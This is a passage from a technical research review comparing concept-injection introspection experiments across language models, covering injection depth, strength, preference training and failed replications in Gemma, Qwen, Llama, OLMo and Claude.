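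Fonseca Rivera and Africa recorded the vectors by the usual method and left them at their natural lengths, so those from layer 11 may well have been weak. Stronger injections at layer 11 would be a good test of this. If Gemma then named the concepts correctly, the original vectors were too weak. If it detected the injections but couldn't name the concepts, the vectors probably didn't contain them.

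The results for Llama 3 8B deserve less weight. At 67% depth, the model detected 88% of injections in the depth test but only 43.3% in the main experiment, which averaged five training runs. That gap is nearly as large as the differences between depths.

After training for the task, Gemma 2 9B detected nearly all injections at layer 35 (83% depth), with only six layers left. If false positives stayed as low as at the default depth, a transformer trained for the task needs only a few layers to produce a correct report. The upper edge in a model without this training is therefore more likely to reflect where its useful components lie than the minimum number of layers needed for the computation.

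### The upper edge

In the trained Gemma 2 9B, the conversion happens gradually, over the layers after the injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured how the injection changed the residual stream at each layer and compared it with the average change at the last layer, which they call the detection direction. Just after the injection at layer 28, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.2 (1 would mean the same direction). It rose steadily to about 0.75 at layer 41, the last layer.

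They also fitted a linear formula that predicts the final change from the original concept vector. Adding the predicted change directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from a normal injection at layer 28. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, slightly below the 0.348 without injection.

A late injection in this model thus fails because the vector is in the wrong form, and it works when the vector is in the right form. The success with the right form is nearly guaranteed by construction, since copying the final change into the final layer should reproduce the final answer. It is more informative that a single linear formula predicts the conversion well for concepts not used to fit it.

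Attention contributed to detection throughout layers 29 to 41. For the concept "anger", the detection probability fell from 0.723 to 0.535 when the researchers fixed the attention outputs in layers 29 and 30 at their values without the injection, and to 0.393 when they did so in all layers from 29 to 41. This gradual decline fits the layer-count version, in which many layers each contribute a little.

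The untrained Gemma3-27B looks more like the fixed-layer version, since the MLP at layer 45 mattered most whether Macar and colleagues injected at layer 29 or 37. But the components that promote "no" continue up to layer 61, so an injection at layer 50 could still weaken some of them. If the readout is fixed but spread over these layers, detection should fall gradually at the upper edge rather than drop suddenly as it does in the invented model.

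Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped injecting at layer 42 in their Qwen model, and the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48. The readout may start at layer 48 wherever the signal enters, or the model may need about six layers after the last injection. Ending the injection at layer 30 and checking whether the rise starts earlier would help distinguish between these explanations.

In Gemma3-27B, the loss of the concept is unlikely to be why late injections fail. As the injection moves to later layers, the detection rate falls but the forced naming rate keeps rising, so the concept still reaches the output even when the model rarely claims to detect it.

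### Lowering the threshold

Macar and colleagues' trained vector is the best evidence that Gemma can have a usable signal of an injection and still report that there was none. They added this vector to an MLP's output in every trial, and trained it to make Gemma name the concept after an injection and report no injection in control trials. They trained it on injections at layers from 29 to 55 and strengths from 2 to 5.

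Adding the vector at layer 29 raised the detection rate for new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, from at most 25.3%, and the introspection rate by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The added vector is the same in every trial, so the information behind these reports must already have been in the model.

Gains also appeared when the concept was injected after layer 29. Macar and colleagues report that the pattern across injection layers stayed much the same, and they conclude that the vector lowers the threshold for an accurate report. If so, the threshold explains much of the curve's height but little of its shape. If a high threshold were the main cause of the edges, lowering it should have widened the band considerably, as at layer 20 in the invented model.

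A lower threshold alone may not explain the absence of false positives. In the invented model, lowering the threshold by 3 raised the false positive rate from 0.7% to 12%. Gemma's rate could stay near zero if its "no" in control trials is far more confident than the −5 assumed in that model. Another possibility is that the vector also makes Gemma more sensitive to injections. The vector's training would have encouraged this, since a vector that only promoted "yes" would have produced wrong answers in the control trials.

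Learned denial is one likely source of the threshold, as the effect of removing Gemma's refusal direction suggests. Macar and colleagues also tested this with several kinds of preference training, each using about 1,000 pairs of answers. In one set, the preferred answer stated that the model has something that plays the role of human feelings, and the rejected answer denied it. After this training, the gap between detection and false-positive rates at strength 2 was larger in all five models they tried.

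The content of the preferred answers mattered more than their tone. Training the models to sound emotional raised detection but also sharply raised false positives. Training them to sound tentative had no clear effect. These tests used only one injection layer per model, so they show that denial lowers reports but can't show whether the effect varies with depth.

In some smaller models, reports fail at every depth tested. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) changed the internal activity of eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. He scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a random altered trial gets a higher detection score than a random unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored about 0.5007. In three of the models he tested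 six depths, from layer 8 to layer 31, and the answers were uninformative at every one.

Neither processing depth nor readout depth easily explains this flat curve, because the signal was still present near the output. According to *OWMI*, the documentation for Ferrara's software, a simple classifier separated altered from unaltered trials without error at layers 20 and 24 in two models. In one of them, Mistral 7B, it also did this at layer 31, the last layer before the answer. Unlike the models, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so the information may have been present in a form the models had never learned to use. A model that Ferrara tested after fine-tuning for this kind of report scored almost 1.

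One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved as the threshold explanation would predict. It gave the same answer about whether anything had changed in every trial that Ferrara could score, but its stated confidence was lower in altered trials and separated them from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. Either a signal too weak to change the answer or a general disturbance that makes the model less sure of any answer could lower its confidence. Telling these apart would require asking the same confidence question after an unrelated factual question.

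## Repeating the sweep in other model families and sizes

Ferrara's small models failed at every depth, while Opus 4.1 had a clear peak. When researchers repeat the experiment in another model, a positive result can support three different claims:

- Some detection occurs. The model claims an injection more often after one than without one. A single layer can show this if there are enough control trials.
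- Detection depends on the injection layer. This takes several layers, each tested at strengths that suit it.
- The peak lies in the same band as in Claude. This takes a sweep from the bottom of the network to the top, scored as Lindsey scored his, by the introspection rate.

A replication often supports only some of these claims. For example, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected at 22 layers at once, so their result supports only the claim that some detection occurs.

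### The results side by side

The Opus 4.1 figures below come from Lindsey. The figures for Gemma, OLMo and layer 75 of Qwen come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and the peaks for Qwen and the larger Llama come from Lederman and Mahowald. The figures for the smaller Llama come from *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025), an earlier version of the study that found success in the first few layers on the sentence task. "Chosen" means the researchers used a layer without showing it was the best.

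| Model | Layers | Layers tested | Best or chosen layer | Relative depth | Score | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not public | Evenly spaced, bottom to top | Best (number not public) | About 67% | Introspection | About 20% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | Early to late | Best: 37 | 60% | Introspection | 18–25% (implied) |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 20–90, every 5 | Best: 30 | 32% | Detection | 53.9% |
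| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 20–90, every 5 | Best: 70 | 74% | Introspection | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | None shown | Chosen: 75 | 80% | Detection | Higher than in Gemma |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 20–90, every 10 | Best: 30 | 24% | Detection | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 20–90, every 10 | Best: 30 | 24% | Introspection | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, second attempt | 126 | 70, 84, 90, 100 | Chosen: 84 | 67% | Introspection | 0 of 400 trials |
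| OLMo-3.1-32B, after preference training | 64 | 19, 22, 25 | Chosen: 25 | 39% | Introspection | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Several, including 9, 15 and 18 | Best: 15 | 47% | Introspection | 20% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the peaks for Qwen and Llama 405B exclude garbled answers and average over injection strengths, while most of the other rates count garbled answers as failures and come from a single strength.

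The evidence that the injection layer matters is strongest in the two largest open models. Each point on their curves comes from more than 3,000 trials before the removal of garbled answers, so chance can't explain why Llama's detection rate is 31.7% at layer 30 and 4.3% at layer 70. The exact locations of the peaks are less certain, because both sweeps start at layer 20 and so skip the bottom 15% of Llama 405B and the bottom 20% of Qwen3-235B. Layer 30 is only the second layer tested in Llama and the third in Qwen.

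The introspection rate peaks between 60% and 74% of the way up the network in Opus 4.1, Gemma and Qwen. However, at its peak layer Qwen also reports injections into a fictional model, so Gemma is the only good match outside Anthropic. Llama 405B is a clear exception. The detection rate peaks in the first third of the network in both of the largest open models. Lindsey didn't plot a separate detection curve for Claude, so we don't know whether Claude's detection rate also peaks there.

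All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025.

### Two successes in ten

Hahami and colleagues used Lindsey's prompt and counted an answer as a success if it was coherent, claimed detection and named the concept. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 20% of the time at the best setting, which was layer 15 with a strength of 9 and a vector averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. Over all settings, the success rate was 3.3%. Hahami and colleagues emphasise that the 20% equals the rate in Claude, and conclude that introspection isn't exclusive to very large models.

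The 20% seems to come from very few trials. The model answered once per concept, with no randomness in its choice of words. The best rates on two of the multiple-choice tasks were 18.2% and 55.6%, which match 2 out of 11 and 5 out of 9. So each setting probably had about ten answers, and 20% would be two successes. The 95% Wilson interval for two in ten is 6% to 51%.

Two successes could also easily occur by luck when there are many settings to choose from. If the true rate were 3.3% in every setting, a setting with ten answers would have two or more successes about 4% of the time, and the chance of this happening in at least one of 50 such settings would be nearly 90%. The main text gives no false positive rate for this test. The result is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3.1 8B can report an injection, and weaker evidence that layer 15 is the best place for it.

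The same model did badly on easier versions of the question. When the researchers asked it to choose between "I have injected a thought" and "I have not", its best accuracy was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. It also never identified both concepts when they injected two.

They were more impressed by Llama's results on another task, which was to classify an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. Its best accuracy was 70%, at layer 18 and strength 9, compared with 25% for guessing. But the right answer at strength 9 is always "moderate", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% there. Across all settings, Llama's accuracy was 18.3%, which is below chance, though garbled answers probably account for part of this. The later version of the study avoided the problem by having Llama compare two injections and swapping their strengths. Llama succeeded at this only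 when the injections were in early layers.

### Fourteen models at seven depths

*Introspection or entropy?* has the widest comparison, with 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The author injected 50 concepts at about 14, 28, 43, 57, 71, 86 and 100% of each model's depth, at five strengths from 3.5 to 6.

The post charts each model's peak introspection rate next to its false positive rate. The chart shows how well each model did at its best setting, but not which layer that setting used. The author accepts that some models sometimes noticed and named an injected concept. This supports the claim that such reports occur in several model families, although the author doubts that they reflect introspection.

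This grid could locate a peak only roughly, even with a success curve for each model. The depths nearest to two-thirds are 57% and 71%, so a model that peaks at 60%, as Gemma does, might look the same as one that peaks at 50%.

The fixed range of strengths, 3.5 to 6, is a bigger problem. Lederman and Mahowald used this range for Qwen3-235B, but Llama 405B reported little until they raised the strength to about 7. A low peak may therefore mean that the injections were too weak for the model being tested. In other models, the same strengths could be high enough to garble the answers.

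### A failed replication in Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's experiment in Llama 3.1 405B and got no successes in 400 injected trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. The researcher injected two concepts, love and all caps, at layer 84 at strengths of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18. Each combination was tested with two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials per version. Further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also had no successes.

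At layer 84, no injection strength produced a coherent answer that named the injected concept. Llama wrote normal text that didn't mention all caps at strengths below about 11, and nonsense that constantly mentioned capital letters at higher strengths. For the concept "love", this change happened at a lower strength.

This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who found both detection and correct naming in the same model. However, the two experiments hardly overlap:

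| | Positive study | Failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 20–90, with the best results at 30 | Mainly 84, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Relative depth | 16–71% | 56–79% |
| Strengths | 7–10 in the main curves | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 |
| Concepts | 821 | 2 |
| Garbled answers | Excluded | Failures |
| Success | Detection and naming scored separately, with lenient naming | Detection and the right name, in that order, in a coherent answer |

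The most important difference between the two studies is the layer. The failed replication tested only the upper part of the network, where Lederman and Mahowald's positive study also found very little. At layer 80, their introspection rate was 0.7%, even with garbled answers excluded. Only one of the replication's five main strengths, 10, lies within their range of 7 to 10. If the true success rate at layer 84 were 0.7%, the chance of seeing no successes in the 80 trials at strength 10 would be more than half.

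The stricter criterion matters less. Lederman and Mahowald accepted loose matches and removed garbled answers, so the stricter criterion would lower the 12.9% they report at layer 30, but probably not to zero. The researcher also ran a copy of the model compressed to 8 bits per number, and suggests that this could have disrupted the injected signal.

The researcher tentatively concludes that introspection as Lindsey measures it comes from Anthropic's own training at the scale of its largest models. The experiment can't support this conclusion because it didn't test the layers where Llama does best. A fair test would inject many concepts at layer 30, at strengths of 7 to 10, and apply the strict criterion.

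Together, the two experiments show that Claude's best relative depth is a poor choice for Llama 405B. The researcher picked layer 84 to match Claude, and both studies found almost nothing in that part of the network. Anyone who copies the two-thirds point to a new model without a sweep could therefore miss an effect at other layers.

### Learning to report the layer from examples

All the experiments so far test models on something their training never covered. Other researchers first gave five open models examples of injections with the right answers, then tested them on a new injection. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, OLMo3-7B, OLMo3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Their weights stayed the same, so any improvement came from the examples in the prompt.

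In the most relevant task, the researchers injected a concept into the user's message at about 15%, 50% or 85% of the model's depth, and the model had to say whether the injection was early, middle or late. In Qwen3-32B, for example, these depths were layers 10, 32 and 54 of 64. The test concept never appeared in the examples.

They also controlled injection strength more carefully than most sweeps do. They scaled each vector to the length of the residual stream at the token where they added it. They then found the highest strength at which the model could still do simple arithmetic, separately for each model, layer and concept, and expressed all strengths as multiples of this limit.

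With enough examples, all five models scored above chance, which was one in three. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-8B came next, and the two OLMo models did worst. With few examples, most models scored below chance because they began their answers with words such as "Sure" instead of one of the labels.

The researchers then injected at layers that hadn't appeared in the examples. Qwen3-32B usually chose the label that fitted best, except in the first seven layers, which it tended to call "middle" or "late". Gemma-4-31B separated early from late injections but rarely answered "middle". The other three models didn't generalise to these new layers.

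This is good evidence that injections at different depths leave different traces, and that some models can use them. It is weaker evidence that the models can detect the depth itself. The vector for each site came from that site, so a model may have learned to recognise early and late vectors instead. For the new layers, the researchers reused the vector from the nearest of the three original sites. In Qwen3-32B, the vector therefore changed from the layer-10 one to the layer-32 one at around layer 21, close to where the correct label changed. Injecting the layer-32 vector at layer 10 would show whether the model responds to the vector or to the injection depth.

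The profile shows which label a model gives at each depth, while Lindsey's shows where a model is most likely to report an injection. A model could classify every depth correctly and still deny every injection when asked Lindsey's question.

In another task, the models had to add two numbers and double the result if they detected a particular injected emotion, such as anger, but ignore injections of other concepts. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B did best again, while OLMo3-7B hardly improved with examples. In a harder version, the models had to summarise a given US constitutional amendment, or the next one if they detected the emotion. Only Gemma-4-31B stayed clearly above the baseline, and it almost solved the task when the emotion was anger.

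These results bear on the claim that models detect injections without access to their content. An anger vector makes a model more likely to write about anger, but it wouldn't obviously make the model double a sum. The model also has to tell anger apart from other injected concepts. But it may do this by responding to the vector as it would to a user message about anger, which the task doesn't rule out. Gemma-4-31B did much worse with fear and disgust, so its access to content is at best uneven.

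### What preference training changes

Models from different families differ in size, training data and how they were trained as assistants. Researchers can isolate the effect of assistant training in OLMo-3.1-32B, because its developers published the model after each stage of training. The model is first pretrained on text. It then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

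Macar and colleagues ran the injection test on all four versions. The base and SFT versions often reported an injected thought when there was none, and their reports didn't distinguish injected trials from controls. The DPO version was the first to make almost no false reports while still detecting some injections.

DPO trains a model to increase the following quantity, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability before DPO began:

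$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, $m$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. SFT only raises the probability of good answers and doesn't show the model what to avoid.

To see which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues took OLMo's SFT version and trained it further on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways. These are some of the results at layer 25 and strength 4:

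| Version of OLMo | Detection minus false positives (points) | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published SFT version | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Published DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| SFT version, then DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| The same, with half of the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| The same, with all pairs swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| SFT version, then imitation of the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
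| Base version, then DPO without SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |

DPO seems to work because it contrasts good answers with bad ones. Imitating the preferred answers didn't help, and neither did DPO with half of the pairs reversed. Another training method that contrasts good and bad answers worked as well as DPO. The subject of the pairs made little difference. Training on mathematics alone gave a gap of +7.8 points, training on multilingual data alone gave +14.9, and leaving out any one subject still gave at least +8.3.

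The model trained to imitate preferred answers named more concepts correctly than the published DPO version (4.6% against 3.5%). But it claimed detection more often without an injection than with one, so its correct reports don't show that it detected the injections.

Macar and colleagues conclude that preference training makes introspection possible, but it may mainly teach the model to say "no" confidently. If an injection weakens any confident answer, it will lower the yes rate in a model that usually says yes and raise it in one that usually says no. The change from −11.5 to +9.8 would fit this explanation if the SFT version said yes in more than half of its control trials. The explanation would also account for why training works with preference pairs about mathematics or code, which have no obvious connection with introspection. Asking each version unrelated questions during an injection,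 such as whether the Earth is flat, would help decide between the two explanations.

The signal may also exist before preference training, which would then teach the model to use it to answer a yes-or-no question reliably. The base version of OLMo 3 32B did well on Rubin and colleagues' sentence task, though only with very large injections in the earliest layers.

The researchers also trained the base version of Gemma3-27B with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. Its detection rate rose to at most 4.6 points above its false positive rate, compared with 38.2 points for the finished assistant. Google's full training evidently includes something that this DPO training doesn't. However, the comparison uses layer 37, which is the best layer for the assistant, and the base version might do better at another layer.

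The jump in Gemma's detection rate without its refusal direction suggests that post-training can also suppress reports. Macar and colleagues found gains from the same change in Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They tested five relative depths from 30% to 70% and estimated detection from the scores of "yes" and "no". Each model's largest gain ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help. Each false positive rate came from only ten control trials, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

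OLMo gained most from removing refusal at layer 38 (59% of its depth), and Gemma at layer 37 (60%). This is another reason not to treat layer 25 as OLMo's peak, and it weakly suggests that the two models are most responsive at a similar depth. But this gain is a different measure from the introspection rate, and the strengths also differed (8 in OLMo and 2 in Gemma).

### Whether size matters

Most of the evidence that larger models do better comes from comparisons between models that differ in more than size. Macar and colleagues suggest that introspection is more robust in larger models, because Qwen3-235B handled a rigid answer format and Gemma3-27B didn't. But those two models also come from different companies and had different training.

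Qwen3-235B's size can be measured in two ways because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. It has 235 billion parameters, but only about 22 billion are active at a time, fewer than the 27 billion in Gemma3-27B. Both counts are smaller than the 405 billion in the largest Llama, yet Qwen had a higher peak detection rate.

Comparisons within a family are more informative, but their results conflict. On the arithmetic task with injected emotions, Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-8B, and OLMo3.1-32B did better than OLMo3-7B. Across families, however, Qwen3-8B identified the injection layer better than OLMo3.1-32B. The logit scores in *Introspection or entropy?* have problems, but they don't show a steady improvement with size either, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen scored far higher than the 32-billion-parameter one.

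None of these comparisons shows how model size affects the best layer. The Qwen3 family would suit a test of this because its models range from under 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. A researcher could run the same sweep in each model, from the first layer to the last, with injection strengths scaled to the residual stream and control questions at every layer. A peak at the same relative depth in models with different numbers of layers would be much better evidence for a common band of layers than a match between Claude and Gemma.
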